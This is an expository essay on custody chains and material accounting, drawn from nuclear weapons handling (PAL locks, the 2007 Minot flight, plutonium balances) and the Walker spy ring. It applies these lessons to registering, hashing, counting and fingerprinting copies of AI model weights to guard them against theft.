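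These documents show that Blair was right on the more important point, that before 1977 a launch crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. It is less clear whether the zeros were the code itself. The 1973 manual describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to the next panel, and the 1977 history also implies that the launch center stored a code. The zeros may therefore have been the dial setting that released the stored code. If so, the Air Force's denial was literally true but misleading, because crews still needed nothing from outside.

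Some people who accept Blair's account see nothing scandalous in it. *The secret code is 00000000*, a mailing-list post, argues that PALs were a defence against physical capture and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That argument fits the silos, which were far from any Soviet army, but is harder to square with the PAL's origins, because Wiesner listed unauthorized use by American forces among the possible aims and Kennedy extended the order to American units.

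The 1977 change had more to do with staffing than with rogue officers. Blair had urged the Air Force to activate the locks in case terrorists seized a launch center. According to his later paper, however, the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would then work more frequent shifts, so the command proposed to let one of the two officers nap on duty. Crews had been doing this for years in breach of the two-person rule. Activating the locks made up for relaxing the rule, because the code was held elsewhere and the officer who stayed awake could not unlock the missiles alone.

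### Britain's reliance on officers

Britain's nuclear missiles have no PALs, physical or electronic, as *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) confirms from public information. John Gower, who commanded two submarines and was later the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control, attributes this to the policy of "last resort". Britain is small enough that one attack could destroy the government and its transmitters, so each prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commander of every missile submarine. The commander opens it only after a long series of checks suggests that such an attack has happened. By then nobody may be left to send a code, so the submarine must carry everything it needs to launch. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, one of the last checks is whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme has gone off the air.

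Britain uses pairs of people and cryptographic checks on the launch order instead of a coded lock. Two authorized operators handle the prime minister's message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the commander authenticate the message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. These steps protect the crew from acting on a forged order but, unlike a code held ashore, do not physically prevent the crew from launching without an order.

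The United States has judged the risk differently. By 1997, according to Bellovin, it had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles, so a submarine can evidently carry one. But the United States also has bombers and land-based missiles, so a submarine that never received its code would matter less to it than to Britain, which has one submarine on patrol at a time and no other nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also preferred people to coded locks. When the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971, it declined and kept a system that involved the military, the KGB and a political officer.

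Britain could fit a lock and keep the code in a safe on board. This would stop someone who could reach the missile controls but not the safe. It would do little to stop the crew as a whole, because the submarine would still carry both the weapon and the means to unlock it, as the Minuteman launch centers did before 1977. Keeping the code ashore would stop a rogue crew, but an attack that destroyed the government could then also leave the submarine unable to fire. Britain has accepted the risk of a rogue crew to avoid this.

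## The 2007 Minot flight, when six warheads left custody unnoticed

Two-person teams and coded locks mainly guard against people who act without permission. But the airmen who towed six nuclear warheads out of a bunker at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, on August 29, 2007, believed they had permission, because the load was on their schedule. The next day a B-52 bomber flew the warheads about 1,400 miles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody missed them for more than 36 hours, Senator Carl Levin said in opening the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

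### How the wrong missiles got onto the schedule

The Air Force was retiring its Advanced Cruise Missiles. Crews at Minot replaced each warhead with an inert payload and sent the missiles to Barksdale under the wings of B-52s. Each flight carried two pylons, or racks, with six missiles on each. The crews had already shipped more than 200 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*.

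The Air Force's own inquiry, Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, traced the mistake to a change in the plan for August 30. The plan originally named pylons GZ203 and GZ377. Some parts in another pylon, GZ358, were due to expire sooner, so maintenance supervisors had it prepared instead of GZ203 and left the warheads in GZ203. Someone updated the detailed job list but not the slides that the munitions squadron used in its meetings.

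The squadron also printed a signed weekly schedule, but nobody followed it. Supervisors brought blank notebooks to meetings and took notes from the slides. On August 23 they rushed their last meeting of the week because of a planned power cut. One of them wrote down GZ203 and GZ377 and later copied them onto a whiteboard. Raaberg's report gives conflicting accounts of which pylon the printed schedule listed, but the slides and the whiteboard both listed the wrong one.

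### From the bunker to the bomber

Live and inert missiles look the same from outside, and Air Force rules allowed bases to store them in the same bunker. To tell them apart, someone had to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the label inside. Crews also had to mark inert pylons visibly, but the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found no written directive on how to do so. Crews had once used orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 Minot was using sheets of paper. Pylon GZ377 had two sheets marked "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", and pylon GZ203 had none.

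After opening a bunker, the team first had to check every missile inside, which the Defense Science Board estimated would take about 45 minutes. On August 29 the team opened GZ203's bunker, which held five loaded pylons, at 8:49 a.m. and had GZ203 outside by 9:12. Crews had started routinely hooking up the trailer during the check, and Raaberg concluded that this time nobody had checked GZ203 at all. One airman claimed to have assigned the check to two colleagues, but one of them, who was new to the work, denied it, and Raaberg found him credible.

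By Raaberg's account, the whole team entered the bunker together, so nobody was alone with the warheads at this point and plenty of people could have noticed a wrong act. But they all believed the pylon was inert, which is the kind of shared failure Sagan warned of in his argument on redundancy.

The tow drivers had to verify the payload again before connecting their trailers. GZ377's driver admitted that he had skipped this step because he was sure his load was inert, which it was. GZ203's trailer also left without a check.

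A supervisor in the maintenance shop nearly stopped the move. When a colleague in weapons handling mentioned the two pylons by telephone, she told him that GZ203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. He promised to call back. The first schedule he checked did not list GZ203, but a member of the tow team told him he had the wrong schedule. He then found the pylon on another schedule and on the whiteboard, and let the move go ahead without calling her. He treated the second schedule and the whiteboard as two confirmations, but both reflected the same planning error. He set aside the only independent evidence he had, which was the supervisor's knowledge of what her shop had done.

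The munitions control center also had to verify the status of both pylons before allowing them to move. Its tracking software correctly listed GZ203 as carrying warheads, but the controller gave permission without checking it. He said no one had trained him to check, and his supervisor confirmed this, although Raaberg wrote elsewhere in his report that controllers had been taught to use the software.

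The crew chief at the aircraft should have verified the payloads before accepting them but did not. The separate crew that attached the pylons followed its manual, which required confirming that each missile was set to "SAFE" but not looking at the payload. A live missile could also pass that check. Loading took eight hours, mostly because of trouble with the inert pylon, and the bomber then sat overnight without special guards.

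The bomber's radar navigator was responsible for the last check at Minot and was supposed to inspect all 12 missiles. The navigator looked at only one, on the inert pylon, and signed a manifest listing 12 unarmed missiles. The navigator told Raaberg that crews learned to do only a spot check. Even a spot check would have found the warheads if it had covered one missile on each pylon. No one in the crew, which came from Barksdale, had ever touched a real cruise missile. They could not have armed or launched the weapons, but in an emergency they could have dropped them without knowing that they were nuclear.

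The bomber landed at 11:23 a.m. on August 30 and sat for another nine hours before a ground crew arrived to unload it. An airman then noticed something odd about the missiles. A supervisor shone a flashlight through the payload window and saw a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. By about 10 p.m., Barksdale personnel had secured all six. The receiving crew discovered the warheads by carrying out the check that everyone at Minot had skipped, not because of an alarm or missing-item report.

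### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board found that the Air Force had dropped a safeguard made for this situation. Crews had once verified serial numbers and signed a formal document when bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next. The Air Force still did this for land-based missile warheads, which travel off base, but had stopped for bomber weapons because they usually moved only within a base for exercises. Raaberg found a 1978 custody-transfer form still available on an Air Force website, apparently unused.

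The remaining checks were also worded unclearly. Checklists told crews to "verify which payload is installed", and some crews did not take this to mean physically looking. The board recommended separate storage for live and inert missiles. This might have helped at Minot even though the two pylons came from different bunkers, because an order to fetch an inert pylon from a bunker reserved for live weapons would have looked wrong from the start.

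The Defense Science Board and a later task force under former defense secretary James Schlesinger also blamed a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by Schlesinger's Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, found that nuclear work had moved to organizations with other priorities and to lower-ranking officers, and that no single Air Force command was responsible for it. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission.

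This decline probably explains why so many bad habits survived, but not as well why particular people skipped a check. Barksdale's bomber crews were among the least prepared for nuclear work, yet its ground crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. The evidence for the more immediate causes is stronger. Crews worked from unofficial schedules, and the control center approved the move without checking records that would have shown the warheads.

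Scheduled inspections had given little warning. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. But in June 2007 an unannounced test found that a two-person handling crew could not properly carry out bunker access and missile checks. The sergeant on that crew was also on the team that moved GZ203 two months later. Raaberg wrote that most units prepared a special team to meet inspectors and kept others out of sight, which would explain why a surprise test of ordinary staff revealed more than the scheduled inspections did.

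### What changed afterwards

The Air Force immediately counted every nuclear weapon in its custody and found them all. By February 2008 it had removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The three inquiries completed by then had made 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out nearly a quarter of them. The Defense Science Board recommended, among other things, bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers and requiring the base's wing commander to approve any movement of a nuclear-capable cruise missile outside the storage area.

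A second case of mislabelling came to light in March 2008, when the military recovered four sensitive parts from the nose sections of nuclear missiles. It had sent them to Taiwan in late 2006 instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates obtained the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. Schlesinger's panel endorsed a new system for tracking the condition and location of every nuclear-related part, and recommended putting the bombers and land-based missiles under one command. The Air Force created such a command in August 2009.

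Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a review about three and a half years after the flight that found improvement but also serious remaining problems. The reviewers wanted fewer inspections. That is easier to defend if the remaining inspections test ordinary crews without notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* reports that a later review found important improvements since 2010, including in inspections.

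### The four parts of a custody chain

A custody chain lets an owner say at any time what an item is, where it is and who is responsible for it. It has four parts:

- Each item has a unique identity, such as a serial number, linked to a record of what it contains.
- Whenever the item changes hands, the giver and the receiver sign for it by that identity.
- The receiver examines the item itself before accepting it.
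- Someone outside the chain regularly compares the records with what is actually there.

This works for objects that people can number, whereas the keepers of plutonium powder have to measure it.

The Minot team moved the pylon on their list and were wrong only about what was in it. A pylon's number therefore gives little protection unless it leads people to a correct description of the contents. Minot had such a description, a sheet listing the pylon's missiles and warheads by serial number. The shipping order required the sheet to travel with the pylon, but the maintenance section left it out.

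Signatures alone would not have helped either, since the navigator signed for 12 unarmed missiles after looking at one. A signed handover records who is responsible, but the receiver catches a mislabelled item only by looking inside. An independent inventory would eventually have shown that a pylon was missing from its bunker, though probably not within the day and a half that the error lasted.

### A mislabelled weight file

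Suppose an AI company finishes training a frontier model and saves the final weights in a folder that automatically tags every new file as an ordinary checkpoint. Each night a routine job copies ordinary checkpoints to a storage system that several hundred researchers can read, so that night it copies the protected weights too. Nobody has stolen anything, and the original file is still in its proper location.

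The company could identify the file by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash whatever their names or tags, and different files almost never share one. But the hash helps only if it is in a register of protected files. If the engineer who overlooked the tag also has to register the file, the same oversight could leave it out. It would be safer for the training system to register every file automatically and use the training run's settings to decide which ones need protection.

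A signed handover would stop the copying job until a named person approved the transfer. But that person might well see "checkpoint" in a queue of hundreds of similar requests and approve it, signing for a description nobody had checked, as the navigator did.

Verification by the receiver is the part most likely to catch the error in time. The storage system would compute each arriving file's hash and look it up in the register before letting anyone open the file. If the hash matched the protected weights, the system would block access and alert the security team. The check has to be automatic and compulsory, because Minot's controllers had software containing the correct information and were free to ignore it.

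An independent inventory could also find the copy, but only by searching for the hash on systems where the file should not be, since a count at the original location would show nothing missing. A weekly search might come days too late, because a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to cross a ten-gigabit network link. Barksdale's crew ended the danger by securing the warheads, but a company that finds a stray copy still has to work out whether anyone made another.

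Hashes also fail when engineers convert weights to a less precise number format, as they often do to save memory. The conversion changes the hash but leaves a model that works nearly as well. Unless the conversion job registers its output as protected, the receiving system will find no match and may let the new file through.

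## Accounting for plutonium and uranium, and counting copies of weights

A custodian can number a warhead and check the number later, but plutonium in a fuel plant arrives as powder or solution and leaves in another form, with some of it stuck to the equipment. The plant therefore has to weigh and analyse the material and compare the result with its records. The comparison can show that material is missing even if nobody saw anyone take it. A similar check would not show that someone had copied an AI company's weights, because the original file would still be there.

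### How a plant keeps its books

American commercial plants follow Part 74 of the federal nuclear regulations, eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended in March 2026. The Department of Energy (DOE) has a separate order for its own materials, *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability*. In an earlier text, DOE (2017) asked managers for "timely and localized detection" of unauthorized removals, which means learning of a loss soon after it happens and knowing which part of the plant it came from.

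These American rules are mainly about employees and intruders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to consider that the thief may be the government that owns the plant. Its inspectors check the accounts of countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, using methods described in its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022).

The IAEA divides plants into material balance areas to set boundaries for the accounts. Staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and, when necessary, everything inside it. They keep a running total, called the book inventory, and periodically compare it with a physical inventory. The American plants with the most weapons-usable material make this comparison at least every six months. Staff list each container once, measure whatever has no reliable earlier measurement, and sign for every transfer between areas that have different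 custodians.

If a seal shows that nobody has opened a container since its last measurement, staff can use the old figure. Otherwise they have to measure the contents again.

The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for waste in manufacturing, so they are not the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The NRC's main threshold is lower, at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the material easiest to steal and use, plants must have a test with at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of that size within three working days.

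How soon an inspector needs to detect a theft depends on what the thief still has to do before using the material. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished weapon parts takes 7 to 10 days, compared with one to three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel. Model weights need no such conversion, so a thief who already has suitable chips and software might have the model running within hours. A weekly inventory could miss the theft until days after that.

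### The material balance

At the end of each period, staff calculate the inventory difference, which the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for":

Inventory difference = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 20.0 kg and ships 18.0 kg. The books show 102.0 kg, but staff find 101.6 kg:

100.0 + 20.0 − 18.0 − 101.6 = 0.4 kg

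The plant appears to be missing 400 grams, but every figure in the sum has some measurement error, so the NRC uses statistical tests to evaluate imbalances. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 150 grams, the apparent loss is about 2.7 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, a plant with no missing material would show an apparent loss at least that large about once in 260 inventories.

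That is a good reason to look for the missing plutonium, and a manager who investigates anything above two standard deviations would do so. The NRC requires a plant to investigate and report an inventory difference only if it exceeds both three standard deviations and, for plutonium, 200 grams. In this example the threshold is 450 grams, so the plant could close its books with 400 grams unexplained unless another test raised an alarm. The rules are stricter for shipments. The plant must investigate if the sender's and receiver's measurements differ by more than two standard deviations and by more than a minimum weight.

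The higher threshold reduces false alarms. A plant that had lost nothing would show a suspicious loss about once in 44 inventories at two standard deviations and once in 740 at three. But at three standard deviations, the plant would have only an even chance of detecting a real loss of 0.45 kg, and a 95 percent chance only if the loss reached about 0.7 kg.

After the inventory, the plant adjusts its books to match what staff found, so the next period starts at 101.6 kg and the missing 0.4 kg drops out of later calculations. A thief can exploit this by taking small amounts over a long time. Someone who took 150 grams every six months would have about a 2 percent chance of setting off the alarm each time. Over five years, the thief would collect 1.5 kg, with about a 20 percent chance of setting off the alarm at least once.

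The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. Adding up the inventory differences over several periods makes the theft easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel while thefts accumulate. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation over ten periods is 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47 kg, so the stolen 1.5 kg is more than three standard deviations. A scale that always reads slightly high would invalidate this calculation, which is one reason the NRC requires plants to keep checking their instruments against known standards.

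### How a bomb's worth can disappear in the error

Measurement error tends to grow with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects for different kinds of plant, as a share of the material in the balance. The last column below shows the amount of plutonium at which one standard deviation reaches 8 kg.

| Plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Plutonium at which the uncertainty equals 8 kg |
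|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1,600 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 800 kg |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 200 kg |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 32 kg |

Suppose someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from spent fuel, during a period when the plant handles 800 kg. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, the balance would have about a 2 percent chance of revealing the theft. Lowering the alarm to two standard deviations would raise the chance to only 16 percent. The IAEA's figures date from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. The NRC holds its strictest category of plants to less than 0.1 percent, but that category excludes reprocessing plants.

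A large discrepancy in plutonium accounts can be innocent. At a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up by 1994 as dust and residue inside the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. The operator later recovered most of it by cleaning and replacing equipment. Until then, inspectors had to rely on estimates of how much was stuck inside. An assumed error of 10 percent in those estimates would have meant an uncertainty of 7 kg, almost enough for a bomb.

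Besides residue, innocent explanations for an inventory difference include clerical mistakes, badly calibrated scales and plutonium thrown out with waste. The IAEA expects some difference at any plant that handles loose material. It also lists "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) among the ways to conceal a theft, because a thief can take an amount that looks like ordinary error. Nobody can tell from the difference alone which explanation is correct. For areas that hold only separate, intact items, the IAEA expects a difference of zero, and any other result calls for investigation.

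Plants can improve their chances of detecting theft by balancing their accounts over smaller areas and shorter periods. If the reprocessing plant closed its balance after every 80 kg, and its error stayed at 1 percent, the uncertainty would fall to 0.8 kg. A sudden theft of 8 kg would then equal ten standard deviations. Someone who spread the theft over all ten periods would take only 0.8 kg in each, so the plant would still need to monitor the cumulative total.

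### Protecting the accounts themselves

A thief who controls the records can conceal a theft larger than the measurement error by inventing a shipment, understating a delivery or recording plutonium as waste. Plants in the NRC's strictest category must therefore be able to detect falsification by any one employee, whatever that person's position. They must also be able to detect falsification by two people working together, one with accounting duties and the other with a role in both the accounts and physical security. This requirement is stricter than the two-person concept, which fails if the two people collude.

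To meet it, the plants keep accounting independent of production and divide the work so that one person's or unit's activities check another's. Independent reviewers assess the system at least once a year. The plants also must not tell their staff that an NRC safeguards inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A similar rule might have made Minot's scheduled inspections more revealing.

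AI companies could adopt all of these measures. The engineers who train and serve a model need to create copies of its weights, but they should not also control the record of how many copies exist.

### Forty copies and a theft

Suppose a company has 40 registered copies of a model's weights. During one week it creates no copies and deletes none, and on Friday its inventory finds 40:

40 + 0 − 0 − 40 = 0

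Suppose that on Wednesday an engineer copied one of the files to a portable drive and took it home. Friday's count is still 40, and the difference is still zero. Measurement error might have hidden a theft at a plutonium plant, but this count is correct because the company still has all 40 of its copies. Counting every hour instead of every week would give the same result.

The material balance works for plutonium because a gram that leaves a plant is no longer inside it. Copying a file of model weights leaves the owner's inventory unchanged, just as photographing a cryptographic key leaves the count of keys correct. Because nothing is missing, a thief who copies weights does not need the tricks that the IAEA watches for, such as borrowing plutonium from another plant before an inspection or replacing stolen fuel with dummies.

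A company that reported a perfect inventory of its weights would therefore show that it had kept track of all its own copies, but it would show almost nothing about whether anyone else had a copy.

### What a register can do

A register of copies is still worth keeping. It should list each copy's location, owner, model version and hash, the reason the copy exists, and the date when someone must renew or delete it.

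Counting copies can help the company find unauthorized ones on its own systems. If the engineer had put the extra copy on another company server, a search of that server would have brought the count to 41 and the difference to −1. The IAEA describes a negative difference as a gain of material. At a plutonium plant, a small gain usually means measurement error, but an extra copy of the weights is an actual file that the company has to explain.

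The search covers only machines that the company knows about and has permission to search, which leaves out machines in employees' homes and perhaps some in a cloud provider's data center. Because hashes miss converted files, the search could also flag every very large file that has no entry in the register. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor. But engineers often split weights into pieces. A two-terabyte model in 64 equal parts would appear as files of about 31 gigabytes each, so the search would need a lower size threshold and would flag more harmless files.

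Some nuclear plants do not have to track items that exist for less than 14 days. The exemption saves paperwork where material soon moves to the next step of a process, but it would leave serious gaps in a register of model weights. A company may start extra servers for a few hours of heavy demand, each with a complete copy of the weights, and a thief needs only enough time to read one copy. People cannot keep track of these copies by hand, so the software that starts and stops the servers should update the register automatically.

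The register can also help confirm deletions. If a company orders the deletion of five of its 40 copies, a search should find 35. A count of 36 would mean that someone had recorded a deletion without carrying it out. The IAEA warns that a plant could similarly overstate how much plutonium it has shipped or discarded and keep the difference. Someone other than the person who deleted the files should do the search, and it should include backups, which can keep a file long after it has disappeared from its folder. If a cloud provider holds copies, the company may have to rely on the provider's statement that they were deleted.

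Naming an owner for each copy of the weights may do the most to prevent theft. Part 74 requires plants to assign responsibility so that the custodian can carry it out. For weights, the owner would need the authority to delete the copy and would regularly have to justify keeping it. Owners who cannot justify keeping a copy should delete it. If a company reduces its copies from 40 to 25, there are 15 fewer that a thief could steal.

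Finally, the register lets the company compare each copy's hash with the original's to find out whether anyone has altered it. It is better to check every copy than a random sample, because if someone had tampered with one copy out of 40, checking ten at random would have only a one in four chance of including it. Nuclear plants often check a sample of their sealed items because examining all of them takes so long, but hashing every copy is practical. A machine that reads two gigabytes per second can hash a two-terabyte file in about 17 minutes, and all the machines can work at once. The software that computes the hash must be outside the tamperer's control, because otherwise the tamperer could make it report the expected value.

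### Accounting for reads

Counting copies does not reveal a theft, but counting the times someone reads the file might. Nobody can duplicate a file without reading it, so a company could compare the data its storage machines send out with the amount that approved jobs needed:

Unexplained reading = data sent − (approved loads × file size)

If a company loads a two-terabyte model onto servers 12 times in a week, its storage should send 24 terabytes. If it sends 26, the extra two terabytes are enough for one complete copy.

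This calculation has some of the same weaknesses as a plutonium balance. Loads fail and start again, and backups and hash checks also have to read the file. A company that loaded the 2-terabyte model 500 times a week would read 1,000 terabytes. If it could not explain 1 percent of that, the unexplained 10 terabytes would be enough for five stolen copies. A thief who took 20 gigabytes a day, about 0.014 percent of the daily traffic, would have the whole file in 100 days.

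The company can measure its material more precisely than the plutonium plant can, because a computer can count bytes exactly, while a scale always has some error. Most of the unexplained bytes come from programs that read the file without a recorded reason, and the company can reduce that number by denying those programs access. If every read requires a registered job, even a small unexplained amount becomes suspicious.

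Looking for theft is even easier where weights should hardly ever travel. Under the eCFR, signs of material flowing "where there should be none" count as an alarm, whatever the inventory shows. The connection between a company's protected machines and the outside world is a similar place, because ordinary answers to users contain far less data than the model. This is part of the case for limiting outgoing data.

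Logs of storage reads and network traffic can both miss a theft. Someone could copy the weights from the memory of a server that had loaded them legitimately, which would cause no extra read from storage. If the thief saved them to a portable drive, no data would cross the network either. An administrator who could edit the logs could hide both kinds of evidence. The NRC's requirement to detect falsification by two people working together would be a good standard for these logs, although it would be expensive to meet.

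### Fingerprinting each copy

A company might also make each copy slightly different so that it could trace a stolen one. It would change some of the weights by tiny amounts, in a secret pattern unique to that copy, and record the pattern in the register. If the weights later appeared on the internet, the company could read the pattern and learn which copy they came from.

Six binary digits can distinguish 40 copies, since they allow 64 combinations. The company could repeat the six digits in many parts of a model with a trillion weights, so that minor damage would not erase them. The changes would have to be small enough to leave the model's performance intact but large enough to survive rounding. A mark in the last digits of each weight would probably disappear if the thief converted the weights to a less precise format. Further training would also weaken it.

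A thief with two copies can compare them to see where they differ, which exposes parts of the pattern, or average them, which might produce a working model that matches neither entry in the register. The company can choose patterns that survive some mixing, but this requires longer marks and becomes harder as the thief obtains more copies.

Even a mark that survives is useful only if the company can examine the stolen model. This is easy if a criminal posts the weights online, but the company may never get the chance if an intelligence agency runs them in its own data center. If the company trained each copy to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, it could test a suspicious online service without seeing the weights. This would require training each copy separately, and it would not help if the thief kept the model private.

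Fingerprinting also complicates the register, because 40 marked copies need 40 hashes instead of the one that identical copies share, and every new server needs its own marked file. A company might reasonably mark only the few copies it gives to partners or outside evaluators, where a leak would otherwise lead to a dispute over whose copy it was.

A fingerprint shows which copy was stolen but not who stole it. If 30 people could read copy 17, the company would have 30 suspects and need its access logs to narrow them down. An insider could also steal a colleague's copy to cast suspicion on that colleague. Fingerprints may still discourage employees who expect a leak to become public, but they offer little protection against a spy whose employer intends to keep the theft secret.

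## The Walker spy ring and two-person integrity for cryptographic keys

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, copied the keys that protected the Navy's radio messages and sold the copies to the Soviet Union. After he retired in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth, who was still serving, supplied him with more. The original keys stayed in the Navy's inventories, so its records did not reveal the copying. The spying went on for about 17 years and ended only because Walker's former wife went to the FBI.

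### Copying a key

Anyone with a receiver can record a radio message, so the Navy enciphers its orders to ships. In *United States v. Whitworth*, Judge Boochever (1988) explained that a cipher system consists of "logic", a mathematical formula, and "keying material", which alters the settings within the formula. The keys came as cards, tapes or printed sheets, and the Navy changed them every day. A key list is a table of the settings for each date. Stations on a network can read each other's messages only if they use the same settings, so the Navy had to keep identical keys on many ships.

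The Soviet Union needed both the right machine and the key for the day a message was sent to decipher a recording of it. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American ship *Pueblo* with a working KW-7 cipher machine aboard. An internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which designs American cipher systems, cites "ample indirect evidence" that the machine went to a research center south of Moscow. The declassified text is available from the National Archives.

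The Soviets may also have built their own cipher machines. Prosecutors accused Whitworth of selling repair diagrams, which an NSA veteran told the jury were "more valuable than the machine itself", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Case Jury Gets Look at Military Secrets Scrambler*. The jury also saw a metal device, smaller than a cigarette pack, that FBI analysts believed the KGB had made to reproduce a Navy cipher machine (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

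Walker mostly supplied keys that had already expired. The person in charge of an expired key had 72 hours to destroy it. According to the NSA history, Walker copied the key cards first. Every few months he left the copies at a dead drop, a hiding place where a Soviet agent would collect them. The Soviets could still use the keys to decipher any message they had recorded while the keys were in force. Later Navy rules set a deadline of 12 hours, which gives a thief less time but still enough to photograph a card, since that takes only seconds.

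Walker met Whitworth in 1970 at a Navy school for radiomen, where Walker was chief instructor. Walker testified that he recruited Whitworth in a San Diego restaurant in September 1974 and suggested to him that the buyers might be organized crime, Israel or a private publisher. Whitworth had left the Navy by then and rejoined it to steal. He photographed keys on Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, and on the aircraft carrier *Constellation*. On the supply ship *Niagara Falls*, he was the custodian of keys for several ships. He later ran the communications center at a naval air station in Alameda, California, and photographed keys in a van in its parking lot. The Soviets contributed $10,000 for the van.

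The payments to Whitworth that Boochever lists add up to $332,000, but the NSA history puts his earnings at about $400,000 and Walker's at more than $1 million. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael, a sailor who stole documents for him.

### Why accounting and clearances missed it

The military tracks its keys much as it tracks warheads. The Department of Defense's communications security (COMSEC) manual for contractors, the *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988), describes the system. Accountable items carry individual numbers, and a central office keeps records of all the material in its accounts. The office compares each account's inventory with those records twice a year, and its auditors may arrive without notice. These checks can reveal that a key card is missing, but they can't detect that someone has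 photographed it.

In a 2005 master's thesis, Army major Laura Heath concluded that the Navy's audits were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". Whitecaps' *masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) reproduces her abstract, in which she also blames excessive access and the division of responsibility among many organizations. Former Navy technicians commenting on a post by the security writer Schneier (2005) objected that she had confused the KW-7 with the KW-37, the machine that protected broadcasts to the whole fleet. The mistake does not affect her point about audits, because the ring sold keys for both machines.

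The 1988 supplement makes one custodian responsible for receiving, transferring, accounting for, safeguarding and destroying an account's material. If Walker's and Whitworth's posts worked the same way, the person best placed to copy a key also helped keep its official records. The strictest nuclear plants avoid this weakness by keeping their accounting independent of production.

The Navy had already caught a spy in a similar position. Nelson Drummond, whom the FBI arrested in 1962, was responsible for receiving, filing and disposing of classified documents at a unit in Rhode Island. He had been selling documents to the Soviets since 1958. The Naval Investigative Service cites an estimate that recovering from the damage would cost $200 million.

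Security clearances were no more effective than accounting. Heath called the Navy's personnel investigations cursory, frequently delayed and based on hunches. But even a thorough check of Whitworth before September 1974 could not have found evidence of spying, because he had not yet agreed to do it. He had a top-secret clearance, and the Navy took him back after he left. After the case, the NSA's head of communications security brought back a special clearance that required a polygraph test for access to ciphers.

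In *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997), Captain Esmond Smith argued that the NSA's procedures would have protected the keys "if universally and uniformly followed". Better discipline might have made the thefts harder, but it would not have fixed the flaw Heath found in the audits.

Soviet ships also kept turning up in the right places to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s the naval intelligence analyst Richard Haver sometimes wondered whether the Soviets were reading the Navy's messages. Investigators usually blamed careless conversations or predictable ship movements instead. Smith suggested that the NSA may have been reluctant to suspect systems and procedures it had created. New equipment would not have helped much, because Walker and Whitworth could have reported the changes and sold the new keys.

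The NSA recognized the danger in general terms. It learned that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with 20 agents targeting North Americans alone. A study under David Boak, the agency's head of communications security, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable, though nobody at the NSA had heard of Walker at the time.

### The report to the FBI

Barbara Walker contacted the FBI in November 1984. She was an admitted alcoholic, and the bureau at first did nothing. Agents in Norfolk, Virginia, took her more seriously, obtained John Walker's Navy file and asked the NSA to interpret it. The NSA replied that if he was a spy, the country had a big problem. The agents then tapped his telephones.

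On May 19, 1985, FBI agents followed John Walker to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of classified documents beside a telephone pole. They arrested him at his motel at 3:30 a.m. the next day.

The FBI had received another lead a year earlier, a typewritten letter to its San Francisco office in which the writer admitted involvement in espionage. Prosecutors later used letters signed "RUS" as evidence against Whitworth. Both leads came from people close to the ring, not from an inventory, an audit or a clearance review.

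### How much the Soviets read

A month after the arrests, the Navy's top officer, Admiral James Watkins, said the Navy had the problem "bounded". That summer Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who had defected, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith takes the figure from a Senate hearing. The U.S. Naval Institute version of his article converts it to more than 160 messages a day over 17 years.

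Yurchenko knew about the operation only because the KGB had asked him to investigate how the Americans caught Walker. He returned to the Soviet Union that November. According to the NSA history, nobody has confirmed his figure or his claim that thousands of people worked on the material. In 1994 a Russian who said he had led the work told American intelligence that he had only 25 people, that their daily output was low and that he knew of no other group.

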